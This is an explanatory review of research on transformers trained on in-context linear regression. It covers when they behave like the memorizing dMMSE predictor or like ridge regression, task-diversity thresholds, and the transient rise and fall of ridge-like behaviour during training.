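# Memorized tasks and ridge regression in transformers trained on in-context linear regression

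## The regression task and its two best predictors

In-context linear regression is a small, fully controlled problem that researchers use to study how transformers, the neural networks behind large language models, learn from examples in their input. A transformer receives a short list of input–output pairs that follow a hidden linear rule and predicts the output for a new input. After training, it may use either of two solutions. One relies on the finite set of rules in the training data and does badly on most others. The other is ridge regression, a standard statistical method (least squares with a penalty on large coefficients) that also works on rules absent from the training data. Training on more rules favours ridge regression, while training for longer can favour the solution that relies on memorized rules.

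In-context learning is learning from examples in the input. In *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*, Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023) illustrate it with word pairs, where a language model continues "up → down, low → high, small →" with "big". The model does this without changing its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. This ability is hard to study in language because nobody can list the tasks in a large text corpus or compute the best possible answer to a prompt. Researchers can do both with linear regression. Garg and colleagues introduced the regression version in 2022 and drew a new rule for every training sequence. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) limited the training data to a finite set of rules and asked whether a transformer could still handle rules outside that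 set.

### The set-up

A task, in this design, is a vector $w$ of $D$ numbers, the regression vector. Before training starts, the experimenters draw $M$ such vectors independently from a standard Gaussian distribution (every coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1) and keep them for the whole run. The number $M$ is the task diversity. To build a training sequence, they pick one of the $M$ tasks with equal probability, draw $K$ inputs $x_1, \dots, x_K$ from a standard Gaussian in $D$ dimensions, and compute the targets

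$$y_k = w^\top x_k + \varepsilon_k ,$$

where the noise $\varepsilon_k$ is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. Raventós and colleagues mostly use $D = 8$, $K = 16$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.25$. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, keep the first two values and halve the noise variance.

Every sequence has new inputs and noise, so only the $M$ vectors recur, and memorizing a whole sequence would not help. A standard run by Raventós and colleagues contains 128 million sequences, so with $M = 1{,}024$ each task appears about 125,000 times, always with different examples.

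The transformer predicts a target at every position of the sequence, not only at the end. For the $k$-th prediction it has the context $S_k$, which consists of the $k-1$ complete pairs so far and the new input $x_k$. The first prediction thus rests on no examples at all and the sixteenth on fifteen. The loss that training minimizes is the squared error of the transformer's predictions $f(S_k)$, averaged over positions:

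$$L(f) = \mathbb{E}\left( \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big( f(S_k) - y_k \big)^2 \right).$$

Carroll and colleagues stress that the loss is averaged over context positions. Many regression methods make the same prediction once the context is long enough, so a loss computed only at the last position would hardly distinguish them.

### Two priors, two posterior means

For any given context $S$, the expected squared error of a prediction splits into two parts:

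$$\mathbb{E}\big( (f(S) - y)^2 \mid S \big) = \big( f(S) - \mathbb{E}(y \mid S) \big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(y \mid S).$$

The second part does not depend on $f$, so the best prediction is the conditional mean of the target. *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?* (2023) gives this short argument in an appendix. Since the noise averages to zero and the target is linear in $w$, this mean equals $\hat{w}_k^\top x_k$, where $\hat{w}_k$ is the mean of the task vector given the examples so far.

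Bayes' theorem supplies $\hat{w}_k$. It starts from a prior $p(w)$, the distribution of tasks before any example, and reweights every candidate $w$ by its likelihood, the probability density of the observed targets if $w$ were the task:

$$\hat{w}_k = \frac{\int w \, p(w) \prod_{j<k} p(y_j \mid x_j, w) \, dw}{\int p(w) \prod_{j<k} p(y_j \mid x_j, w) \, dw}.$$

This is the posterior mean. With Gaussian noise, the likelihood is proportional to $\exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{j<k} (y_j - w^\top x_j)^2\right)$ for any prior, so the choice of prior determines the predictor. The experiment has two candidate priors.

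One is the distribution that the training data actually have, in which each of the $M$ tasks has probability $1/M$. The integrals then become sums over the training tasks $w_1, \dots, w_M$:

$$\hat{w}_k^{\text{dMMSE}} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{j<k} (y_j - w_i^\top x_j)^2\right)}{\sum_{i=1}^{M} \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{j<k} (y_j - w_i^\top x_j)^2\right)}.$$

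Raventós and colleagues call the result the discrete minimum mean squared error estimator, or dMMSE. It is an average of the training tasks, weighted by how well each fits the context. Computing it requires all $M$ vectors, so a transformer that implements it must store them in its weights in some form. For this reason, dMMSE is also called the memorizing predictor.

The other prior is the Gaussian from which the experimenters drew the tasks. Write $X$ for the matrix whose rows are the inputs so far and $y$ for the list of their targets. The posterior is then proportional to

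$$\exp\left( -\tfrac{1}{2\sigma^2} \lVert Xw - y \rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2} \lVert w \rVert^2 \right).$$

This is itself a Gaussian in $w$, so its mean lies at its peak, and the peak is the vector that minimizes $\lVert Xw - y \rVert^2 + \sigma^2 \lVert w \rVert^2$. That is least squares with a penalty on the length of $w$, in other words ridge regression. Setting the gradient to zero gives

$$\hat{w}_k^{\text{ridge}} = \left( X^\top X + \sigma^2 I \right)^{-1} X^\top y ,$$

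with an estimate of zero before the first example. The strength of the penalty, which statisticians usually have to tune, here follows from the noise variance. No training task occurs in the formula, which is why ridge is the general predictor.

dMMSE is optimal on the training tasks for every finite $M$, because its prior is exactly the task distribution used to generate the training sequences. Ridge has the wrong prior for these tasks, so its loss is higher. On new tasks drawn from the Gaussian, ridge is optimal and dMMSE has the higher loss.

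The difference shrinks as $M$ grows. Dividing the numerator and denominator of the dMMSE formula by $M$ turns each into an average over $M$ independent Gaussian draws, which tends to the corresponding integral under the Gaussian prior by the law of large numbers. Carroll and colleagues note that, for a fixed context, the dMMSE estimate converges to the ridge estimate with probability one. Ridge is therefore nearly optimal on the training tasks when $M$ is large, but at any finite $M$ a predictor can still lower its training loss by specializing. The convergence is slow in high dimensions. Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024) point out in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* that dMMSE is a kernel smoother, a method that averages over stored points and gives more weight to nearby ones. For such a method to do well on new tasks, the number of stored points must grow exponentially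 with the dimension, because almost any new task must have a training task close to it.

On sequences from the training tasks, the two predictors differ most when the context holds few examples, because the prior matters most then and both estimates approach the true vector as examples accumulate. Before any example, ridge predicts zero, while dMMSE predicts with the plain average of the $M$ tasks. With fewer than $D$ examples, infinitely many vectors fit the data about equally well, and the ridge estimate is a short one with no component in directions that the inputs have not covered. dMMSE has only $M$ candidates, and when $M$ is small, one or two examples can rule out nearly all of them. Carroll and colleagues find the same pattern in trained transformers, whose losses vary most with $M$ at the first five positions.

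### A worked example in one dimension

Let $D = 1$ and $M = 2$, with training tasks 1 and −0.5 and noise variance 0.25. The factor $1/(2\sigma^2)$ is then 2.

Suppose a sequence comes from task 1 and its first example is $x = 1$, $y = 0.9$. Task 1 misses this target by 0.1 and task −0.5 misses it by 1.4. Their weights are $e^{-2 \times 0.01} \approx 0.98$ and $e^{-2 \times 1.96} \approx 0.02$, which add up to almost exactly 1, so the dMMSE estimate is $0.98 \times 1 + 0.02 \times (-0.5) \approx 0.97$. In one dimension the ridge formula reduces to $\sum xy / (\sum x^2 + \sigma^2)$, which gives $0.9/1.25 = 0.72$. After one example, dMMSE is off by 0.03 and ridge by 0.28.

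The ridge figure follows from a textbook result. For normal data with a normal prior, Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes (2025), in *The Bayesian Way*, derive the posterior mean as a weighted average of the prior mean and the sample mean, with more weight on the sample mean as the sample grows. Here the prior counts as a quarter of an observation at zero, which pulls 0.9 down to 0.72.

Now suppose the sequence comes from a new task, 0.3, and every example is $x = 1$, $y = 0.3$, with no noise.

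| Examples in context | dMMSE estimate | Ridge estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.29 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

The best dMMSE estimate in the table is the one without any examples, but only because the average of the two training tasks happens to lie near the new task, 0.3. As examples are added, the estimate gets steadily worse because it moves towards task 1, which is wrong but slightly closer to the new task than task −0.5 is (0.7 away rather than 0.8). This difference multiplies the odds in favour of task 1 by $e^{0.3} \approx 1.35$ with each example, so they are about 4.5 to 1 after five examples and about 400 to 1 after twenty.

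This is a general property of Bayesian inference with a prior that excludes the truth. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* proves that, under suitable conditions, the posterior concentrates near the closest distribution the prior allows, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For the regression task, Lu and colleagues show that in long contexts the dMMSE weights exponentially favour the training task closest to the new one. A long context therefore tends to separate the two predictors on new tasks, although it brings them together on training tasks.

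### Comparing a transformer with the two predictors

The in-distribution loss of a transformer is the loss $L$ on sequences from its $M$ training tasks. It is a test error because the inputs and noise are new. The out-of-distribution loss is the same average over sequences whose tasks are newly drawn from the Gaussian. The term "out-of-distribution" is a little strong, because the $M$ training tasks were drawn from the same Gaussian. Because of the noise, neither loss can be lower than $\sigma^2$.

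Ridge has the same expected loss on both kinds of sequence, apart from chance variation in which $M$ tasks are drawn. Lu and colleagues therefore measure memorization by the difference between a model's losses on the two. A large gap means that the model does better on its training tasks than on tasks in general.

Losses alone do not identify the function that a transformer computes, as two different functions can have equal losses. Raventós and colleagues therefore also compare predictions directly, by the mean squared difference

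$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\left( \frac{1}{KD} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big( f(S_k) - \hat{y}_k \big)^2 \right),$$

where $\hat{y}_k$ is the prediction of either dMMSE or ridge on the same context. They compute it on sequences from the training tasks and on sequences from new tasks, which makes four distances for each transformer.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, combine the distances to the two predictors in one number. With $d$ for the distance between two sets of predictions, their relative distance is

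$$d_{\text{rel}} = \frac{1}{2} \left( 1 + \frac{d(f, \text{ridge}) - d(f, \text{dMMSE})}{d(\text{ridge}, \text{dMMSE})} \right).$$

It is 0 for a transformer that matches ridge exactly and 1 for one that matches dMMSE. A value near one half is ambiguous because the transformer may lie between the two predictors or be equally far from both. Wurgaft and colleagues also report the absolute distances.

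### Two orderings and a puzzle

Wurgaft and colleagues plot the relative distance on a map whose axes are task diversity and training steps. Transformers behave like dMMSE in one region and like ridge in another, and which region comes first depends on the direction one moves across the map.

To vary task diversity, a separate transformer is trained for each value of $M$, with the length of training fixed. Transformers trained on few tasks end up close to dMMSE, and those trained on many end up close to ridge. The task-diversity threshold is the value of $M$ at which the outcome changes. In this comparison, the memorized solution comes before the general one only in that it appears at smaller values of $M$, since no single transformer moves from one to the other.

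Along the training-time axis, the map follows one transformer with $M$ fixed. At intermediate values of $M$, the transformer first approaches ridge, the general solution, and later moves towards dMMSE, the memorized one. Carroll and colleagues call this transient ridge and contrast it with "grokking", in which a network trained on modular arithmetic first memorizes its training examples and later generalizes.

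Both orderings are odd because the training loss depends only on the $M$ training tasks, not on the Gaussian. dMMSE is the best predictor for those tasks, and Raventós and colleagues remark that the objective explicitly pushes the transformer towards it. A transformer that behaves like ridge has a higher training loss than one that behaves like dMMSE. The two predictors converge at large $M$, but this does not resolve the problem, because Raventós and colleagues found transformers that matched ridge at values of $M$ where dMMSE was still far worse than ridge on new tasks.

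It is not clear why ridge appears at all. Wurgaft and colleagues ask more narrowly why a transformer that lacks the capacity to memorize its tasks should settle on the solution that fits the distribution behind them, when it could settle on any number of other imperfect solutions. Panwar and colleagues suggest that a bias of training towards simple functions may be responsible. Carroll and colleagues reply that such a bias could explain why ridge emerges early but not why it later fades, while the lower loss of dMMSE explains why ridge fades but not why it emerged.

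## Experiments on how many training tasks are needed

Raventós and colleagues found that the number of training tasks, $M$, determines whether a transformer behaves like dMMSE or ridge. They trained a separate transformer for each of many values of $M$, up to $2^{20}$ (about a million), mostly on 8-dimensional tasks.

The transformers have the architecture of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and come in two sizes. The base model has 8 layers and represents each sequence element as an embedding, a vector of 128 numbers. The small model has 4 layers and embeddings of 64 numbers. A standard run takes 500,000 training steps, each on a batch of 256 new sequences. The learning rate, which scales the weight updates, rises steadily during the first half of the run and falls to zero during the second.

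### The change from dMMSE to ridge

With up to about $2^6 = 64$ training tasks, the base model's loss closely follows that of dMMSE, so the model is nearly optimal on the training tasks but much worse than ridge on new ones. With more tasks, its loss moves away from that of dMMSE and towards that of ridge on both training and new tasks. This makes the model much better on new tasks but worse than dMMSE on the training tasks.

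The change occurs over many doublings of $M$, so the loss curves show no sharp boundary. Any value read off them would also depend on how long training lasted. Raventós and colleagues therefore located the boundary by measuring how each transformer responded to more data.

### Locating the threshold

If $M$ stays fixed and the number of training sequences grows, the transformer sees more examples of every task. One would expect this to help it memorize the tasks, and so move towards dMMSE at every value of $M$. Raventós and colleagues tested this by raising the batch size from 256 to 512 and then to 1,024, with the number of steps unchanged.

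With up to $2^{14}$ tasks, more data brings the transformer's predictions on training tasks closer to dMMSE, as expected. Between $2^{10}$ and $2^{14}$ tasks, more data also moves its predictions further from ridge on both training and new tasks. In this range, increasing the amount of data without adding tasks therefore makes the transformer worse at solving new tasks.

With $2^{15}$ or more tasks, the effect reverses, and more data brings the predictions closer to ridge on both kinds of sequence. In a plot of the distance from ridge against $M$, with one curve for each batch size, the curves cross between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ tasks (16,384 and 32,768). The crossing point is the task-diversity threshold of the base model.

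The method resembles finite-size scaling in physics. A phase transition, such as the loss of magnetism in a heated magnet, looks gradual in a small system and becomes sharper as the system grows. Here the number of sequences per task corresponds to the system's size. Raventós and colleagues infer that the gradual change from dMMSE to ridge would become a jump if every task appeared infinitely often. For the base model, they extrapolate from a fourfold increase in data.

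Transformers trained on more tasks than the threshold still have ample opportunity to memorize them. With $2^{15}$ tasks, a standard run contains about 3,900 sequences per task, and a run with the largest batch size contains about 15,600. The transformer trained with the largest batch size is nevertheless closer to ridge regression.

Several control runs support this way of measuring the threshold. When Raventós and colleagues doubled the number of steps instead of the batch size, the curves crossed at the same place. They also compared three runs that used the same amount of data: 1 million steps with batches of 128, 500,000 steps with batches of 256, and 250,000 steps with batches of 512. At every $M$, the distance from dMMSE was the same for all three transformers, and so was the distance from ridge. The total number of sequences therefore matters more than how they are split into batches.

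The small model has a lower threshold, between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$ tasks (2,048 and 4,096). The threshold stayed in this range when Raventós and colleagues trained the model for 2 million steps, on eight times the standard amount of data. In those runs, each of 4,096 tasks appears about 250,000 times. Undertraining could explain the threshold only if memorization needs far more data than this.

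### Tasks between the training tasks

An average over all new tasks mixes those that happen to lie near a training task with those that lie far from any. To separate them, Raventós and colleagues tested the transformer on tasks along a path between two training tasks $w_i$ and $w_j$:

$$w_\alpha = \frac{\lVert w_i \rVert + \lVert w_j \rVert}{2} \cdot \frac{\alpha w_i + (1-\alpha) w_j}{\lVert \alpha w_i + (1-\alpha) w_j \rVert}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1 .$$

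The first factor sets the length to the average of the two endpoints' lengths, and the second gives the direction. The length is set separately because a plain average of two vectors can be much shorter than either. The path starts and ends at training tasks, but its middle is usually far from all of them.

The losses are averages over many such pairs. With $2^5$ training tasks, the transformer matches dMMSE along the whole path and is much worse than ridge in the middle. With $2^{10}$ tasks, it does better than dMMSE in the middle but worse than ridge. With $2^{15}$ tasks, just above the threshold, it does as well as ridge even in the middle. dMMSE does poorly in the middle at all three values of $M$.

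### Blurred memory as an explanation

A simple explanation would be that the transformer memorizes its training tasks but lacks the precision to store them all accurately. If it stored each of several thousand task vectors only roughly, the stored tasks would blur together and begin to resemble the Gaussian they were drawn from. This imprecision alone might then produce predictions close to those of ridge regression.

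Raventós and colleagues built a predictor of this kind, the smoothed dMMSE. Its prior replaces each training task with a small Gaussian cloud of variance $\epsilon^2$ centred on that task. For a single cloud, the posterior mean is

$$\hat{w}^{(i)} = \left( \tfrac{1}{\sigma^2} X^\top X + \tfrac{1}{\epsilon^2} I \right)^{-1} \left( \tfrac{1}{\sigma^2} X^\top y + \tfrac{1}{\epsilon^2} w_i \right).$$

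This is ridge regression with a penalty that pulls the estimate towards the training task $w_i$, rather than towards zero as in ordinary ridge. The smoothed predictor averages these $M$ estimates, giving more weight to the clouds that fit the context better. As $\epsilon$ tends to zero, every cloud shrinks to a point and the predictor becomes dMMSE.

For each $M$, Raventós and colleagues tested the blurred-memory account in its strongest form by choosing the $\epsilon$ with the lowest loss on new tasks. The smoothed predictor does better on new tasks than dMMSE, but the transformer does better than both from $2^{13}$ training tasks onwards. They conclude that the transformer's algorithm is more sophisticated than a memory with limited precision.

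The comparison rules out only one kind of blurred prior, in which a Gaussian cloud with standard deviation $\epsilon$ is centred on each training task. This prior has a variance of roughly $1 + \epsilon^2$ per coordinate, while the true Gaussian has a variance of 1. A prior that also moved the centres towards zero could keep the correct variance, and with the centres at zero and $\epsilon = 1$ it would be exactly the ridge prior. The experiment does not test whether the transformer uses a prior with the centres moved only partway, which would retain a faint trace of the training tasks.

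Raventós and colleagues also tested whether transformers that fail to memorize compute ridge whatever distribution the tasks come from. They drew the coordinates of each task from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian, so ridge was no longer the best general predictor. They approximated the best one with a transformer trained on a new task in every sequence. The base model again had a threshold between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ tasks, above which more data improved its predictions on new tasks. They conclude that transformers trained on more tasks than the threshold learn the best predictor for whichever distribution produced the tasks. They call this behaviour non-Bayesian because it departs from the Bayesian predictor for the training tasks themselves.

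### Dimension

More dimensions leave more room for tasks that resemble none of the training tasks. Raventós and colleagues measured the threshold in 8, 16 and 32 dimensions. They increased the number of examples in proportion to the dimension, and did the same with the noise variance to keep the signal-to-noise ratio constant. They also used a larger transformer, with 12 layers and embeddings of 256 numbers, so that it could carry out ridge regression in 32 dimensions.

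The thresholds were roughly $2^{14}$, $2^{15}$ and $2^{16}$, so the number of tasks needed doubled each time the dimension doubled. This is far slower than for dMMSE, which needs exponentially more tasks as the dimension grows to do well on new tasks. A threshold of the form $c^D$ that started at $2^{14}$ in 8 dimensions would have reached $2^{28}$ in 16. Three rough values are not enough to establish that the growth is exactly linear, but they rule out growth close to that exponential rate.

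At the largest task count, $2^{20}$, the transformer's distance from ridge hardly changes with the dimension, whereas dMMSE moves steadily away from ridge.

### Regularization and model size

Weight decay is a common form of regularization that pulls a network's weights towards zero during training. Raventós and colleagues varied its strength over three orders of magnitude in the base model, and the threshold fell with each increase. They suggest that, without weight decay, implicit regularization in ordinary training may produce the change to ridge regression.

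Transformers with more weight decay had a lower threshold, but above it they made worse predictions, further from ridge than those of transformers with less weight decay. The threshold marks where additional data begins to move a transformer towards ridge, and doesn't measure how close the transformer gets.

Larger models can need more training tasks before they generalize. Widening the embeddings or adding layers raised this task threshold in the small model, but widening the embeddings made no difference in the base model. Raventós and colleagues suggest that capacity constrains the small model but not the base model. If so, limited room to store the training tasks could partly explain the small model's threshold, but it explains the base model's less well.

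A later paper, *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026), separates two such causes. One threshold depends on speed, because memorization takes longer as the number of tasks grows, while the general solution takes about the same time to form. The other probably depends on capacity, because a transformer can represent and retrieve only so many distinct tasks. Having two causes would explain why model size matters in some experiments and not in others.

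### Distances between trained transformers

Two networks can make similar predictions with very different weights, so Raventós and colleagues asked whether a transformer trained on many tasks ends up in the same part of weight space as one that never sees a task twice. Training without repeated tasks corresponds to $M = \infty$ and leads to ridge regression.

They used linear mode connectivity, a test of whether the loss stays low on the straight line between two sets of weights. For weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, they computed the loss barrier at the midpoint:

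$$L\left( \frac{\theta_1 + \theta_2}{2} \right) - \frac{L(\theta_1) + L(\theta_2)}{2} .$$

A barrier near zero suggests that both networks lie in the same basin, a connected region of low loss. A high barrier means that averaging the weights produces a network much worse than either.

For each $M$, including infinity, they trained four small models with the same initial weights, inputs and noise but different draws of tasks, so any separation must come from the tasks. They then paired every finite-$M$ model with every infinite-$M$ model and measured the loss barrier between them on the finite-$M$ model's training tasks. Pairs of infinite-$M$ models served as the baseline.

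The barrier is large below $2^{13}$ tasks and small from about $2^{13}$ onwards. Models trained on many tasks are also closer to the infinite-$M$ models in plain distance. The barrier disappears somewhat above the small model's threshold of $2^{11}$ to $2^{12}$ tasks. So just above the threshold, more data already moves the predictions towards ridge, although a barrier still separates the weights from those of the infinite-$M$ models.

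### Lower thresholds in a two-layer transformer

Carroll and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different transformer and found that the change from dMMSE to ridge happened at much smaller values of $M$. At the end of training, their transformers approximated dMMSE when $M$ was at most 128 and ridge when $M$ was at least 362. The transformers trained on 182 and 256 tasks ended up between dMMSE and ridge. Their loss was still falling very slowly when training stopped, so longer training might have changed this result.

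The value 362 is about 1/8 of the small model's threshold in the earlier work and about 1/64 of the base model's. The experiments differ in many ways, as the following table shows.

| | Base model (2023) | Small model (2023) | Two-layer model (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Embedding size | 128 | 64 | 512 |
| Attention heads | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Noise variance | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
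| Batch size | 256 to 1,024 | 256 and 512 | 1,024 |
| Training steps | 500,000 or 1 million | 500,000 or 2 million | 150,000 |
| Learning rate | Rises, then falls to zero | Rises, then falls to zero | Rises for a third of the run, then stays constant |
| Sign of the threshold | More data begins to favour ridge | More data begins to favour ridge | Final predictions match ridge |
| Change to ridge | Between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks | Between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks | Between 128 and 362 tasks |

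The two-layer model trains on 154 million sequences in total, similar to the 128 million in a standard run of the base model.

The groups in the last two rows measured different quantities. Carroll and colleagues judged each transformer by its predictions at the end of one run, while Raventós and colleagues looked for the point where the effect of more data reverses. By the first criterion, the base model changes no later than the two-layer model. The base model's loss begins to diverge from dMMSE's at about 64 tasks, whereas the two-layer model still approximates dMMSE at 128.

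Capacity may explain some of the remaining difference, since Carroll and colleagues found slightly lower thresholds in three smaller versions of their transformer. Neither group varied the noise on its own or compared the two learning-rate schedules, so the effect of these choices is unknown. The change goes in the same direction in both experiments, but the regression problem alone does not determine the value of $M$ at which it occurs.

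The transformers in the two-layer experiment are easier to compare with each other because they all start from the same initial weights and their task sets are nested. The set of 256 tasks contains the set of 128, for example, and the first task belongs to every set. Carroll and colleagues could therefore test all the transformers on the same sequences, drawn from a task that each had seen in training.

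### Replications in other networks

Wurgaft and colleagues trained transformers for 100,000 steps under a range of regression conditions and found the shift from dMMSE to ridge in every condition. They describe the effect of task diversity as very robust.

The effect does not depend on attention, the mechanism by which transformers combine information from different positions. *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks* (2024) reports the same experiment with multilayer perceptrons, neural networks without attention that take in the whole context at once. With few tasks, their error follows that of dMMSE, and as the number of tasks grows, it quickly switches to following that of ridge regression. The transformer used for comparison switches at a somewhat smaller number of tasks.

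The shift appears even in a random-features network, whose internal features stay essentially at their random initialization. Turnbull and Simon (2026) repeated the experiment with such a network in 8 dimensions in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*. On new tasks, the network's error follows that of dMMSE only up to 4 training tasks, then approaches that of ridge until about 64. It never quite reaches ridge, which Turnbull and Simon attribute partly to the limited context length. They also question whether the number of tasks is the right variable, since in their account it matters mainly because larger sets of tasks look more Gaussian.

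A single transformer may also contain both solutions. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, trained small transformers on four kinds of synthetic sequence, one of them linear regression in 6 dimensions. They report that the same model can retrieve a memorized task when one fits the context and infer an unfamiliar task from the context when none does. The model represents unfamiliar tasks in directions nearly perpendicular to those it uses for memorized tasks, and these directions appear only when the number of training tasks is large enough. If this holds for regression in general, a transformer can be close to dMMSE on training tasks and close to ridge on new ones, so testing it on only one of these groups would miss the other behaviour.

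### Similarity between tasks

In the experiments so far, the training tasks and the new tasks come from the same distribution, so adding training tasks fills the same region more densely. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) instead varied the region that the training tasks come from. Their tasks are vectors of length 1 in 10 dimensions, and the training tasks all lie in a spherical cap, the region within an angle $\phi$ of one fixed direction. At $\phi = 15°$ the training tasks are all similar, and at $\phi = 180°$ they cover the whole sphere.

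In the main experiment, Goddard and colleagues trained a 10-layer transformer on each of 12 caps, with 50 examples per sequence, and tested it on narrow bands of tasks at increasing angles from the cap's centre. Every training sequence had a newly drawn task, so there was no finite list to memorize, but a transformer could still specialize by assuming that the task was in its training cap.

Transformers trained on caps of less than about 120° do well inside the cap and worse outside it, though they show some ability to generalize beyond the cap from about 45°. Those trained on larger caps do about equally well everywhere, including on tasks that point almost exactly away from the cap's centre. With a noise variance of 0.25, transformers only do about equally well everywhere once the cap reaches about 135°.

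These transformers also depart from the Bayesian predictor for their training data. Goddard and colleagues point out that, for a task outside the cap, a predictor whose prior is confined to the cap can at best return the nearest task inside it. The transformers have a lower error on tasks opposite the cap than that nearest task would give.

Specialization also helps when the context has few examples. Transformers trained on small caps then have lower error inside the cap than ordinary least squares, which is ridge without the penalty. Similarly, dMMSE has lower error than ridge on its training tasks.

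A cap of 120° contains 75% of a sphere's surface in 3 dimensions and about 94% in 10 dimensions, where most of the surface lies close to the equator. Goddard and colleagues found the change near 120° in both cases, so the share of the surface that training covers does not determine where the change happens. The angle was also the same for transformers with 2, 3 and 10 layers. By contrast, the threshold in the number of tasks rises with the dimension and, in the small model of Raventós and colleagues, with the number of layers.

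Goddard and colleagues then varied both kinds of diversity together. They trained 480 transformers, four for each combination of 12 angles and 10 task counts from 4 to 2,048. Three outcomes appear:

- With few tasks, the transformer does badly on new tasks both inside and outside the cap.
- With many tasks from a small cap, it does well on new tasks inside the cap and badly outside it.
- With many tasks from a large cap, it does well everywhere.

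The boundary of the third region runs diagonally, so a transformer trained on a wider range of tasks needs fewer training tasks to reach it. On tasks within the cap that lie between two training tasks, transformers trained on few tasks do about as well as dMMSE, and those trained on many do better, whatever the size of the cap.

Goddard and colleagues cite experiments by Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025) in which transformers failed on tasks perpendicular to all those in training. Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* for a single layer of linear attention, a simplified version of the transformer's attention mechanism. Their training tasks come from several low-dimensional subspaces that partly overlap. The model generalizes to every subspace within the span of the training subspaces (all the directions that combinations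 of training tasks can reach), including regions where no training tasks occur. Outside the span, the model fails, and its error depends on the angle between the test subspace and the training subspaces.

The theorem fits the failure on perpendicular tasks but does not explain the change at 120°, because even a very small cap contains vectors that span the whole space, so the span is the same at 15° as at 180°. Kwon and colleagues identify which directions training must include, and the spherical-cap experiments show that a standard transformer also needs the tasks to be spread widely among those directions.

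## Experiments on how behaviour changes during training

The threshold experiments compare transformers at the end of training. In transient ridge, a transformer approaches ridge and later moves away towards dMMSE. To observe this, researchers have to test the same transformer repeatedly during training.

During the departure, the transformer gets worse at new tasks, which looks like overfitting. In ordinary overfitting, a network fits the noise in examples it sees many times. Here only the $M$ task vectors recur, so the transformer can overfit only to those tasks.

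### Early evidence

To check whether undertraining could explain their threshold, Raventós and colleagues tracked the small model's distance from ridge through runs of 500,000 and 2 million steps, with batches of 512 sequences. Below the threshold, the distance falls early in training, reaches a minimum at step $t^*$, and then rises as the transformer approaches dMMSE. Above the threshold, it falls throughout the run. They call $t^*$ the early stopping time because a transformer below the threshold is closest to ridge regression if training stops there.

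The turning point comes later when there are more tasks. For $M$ up to $2^{10}$, Raventós and colleagues fitted a straight line to $\log t^*$ against $\log M$, which gives

$$t^* \propto M^{0.47}.$$

With four times as many tasks, the transformer therefore turns away from ridge after about twice as many steps ($4^{0.47} \approx 1.9$).

The fit fails above $2^{10}$ tasks. It predicts a turning point before the end of the 2-million-step runs, but the distance from ridge was still falling when they ended. Above the threshold, the curves also closely resemble that of a transformer that receives a new task in every sequence. Raventós and colleagues infer that transformers learn differently on the two sides of the threshold, and that undertraining is not the whole explanation. They caution that their runs were finite and that their learning rate decayed to zero after peaking at 250,000 steps. A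 transformer with a late turning point would therefore have changed only slowly.

Later experiments follow the out-of-distribution loss instead of the distance from ridge. On new tasks the two measures are equivalent. Ridge is the conditional mean of the target when tasks come from the Gaussian, so the split of the squared error into two parts gives

$$L_{\text{out}}(f) - L_{\text{out}}(\text{ridge}) = \mathbb{E}\left( \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big( f(S_k) - \hat{y}_k^{\text{ridge}} \big)^2 \right),$$

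where $L_{\text{out}}$ is the out-of-distribution loss. The right-hand side is the squared distance from ridge on new tasks, up to a constant factor. The step with the lowest out-of-distribution loss, called the critical time, is therefore also the step at which the transformer is closest to ridge on new tasks. It is the same step as $t^*$ if the distance behind $t^*$ refers to new tasks, as the main text of Raventós and colleagues has it. (A figure caption refers to the training tasks instead.)

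### Forgetting

Panwar and colleagues call the effect "forgetting" because the transformer loses the general solution as it moves towards the best predictor for its training tasks. They first saw this in experiments with other families of functions, and then studied it in linear regression, where it was clearest.

Their set-up is almost the same as that of the base model in the threshold experiments. They trained one transformer for each power of two from $M = 2$ to $M = 2^{20}$ and recorded both losses throughout training. The runs fall into four groups:

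- With 2 to 8 tasks, the out-of-distribution loss never drops below its starting value, and the transformer ends up at dMMSE.
- With 16 to 64 tasks, the out-of-distribution loss falls and then rises again. It stays above the in-distribution loss throughout, and the transformer ends up at dMMSE.
- With 128 to 2,048 tasks, the out-of-distribution loss falls until it equals the in-distribution loss and matches that of ridge. It then rises, and the transformer ends up between ridge and dMMSE.
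- With 4,096 or more tasks, the two losses are the same throughout training, and the transformer ends up at ridge.

The paper's main text counts only the third group as forgetting, while its appendix also includes the second. Transformers in the second group also improve on new tasks for a while, but they never reach ridge regression.

The run with $M = 2^8 = 256$ illustrates the third group. When its out-of-distribution loss is lowest, the transformer agrees with ridge at every context length. It then gradually moves away from ridge, and at the end of training its loss on new tasks is roughly midway between those of ridge and dMMSE, even though it has seen each task about 500,000 times.

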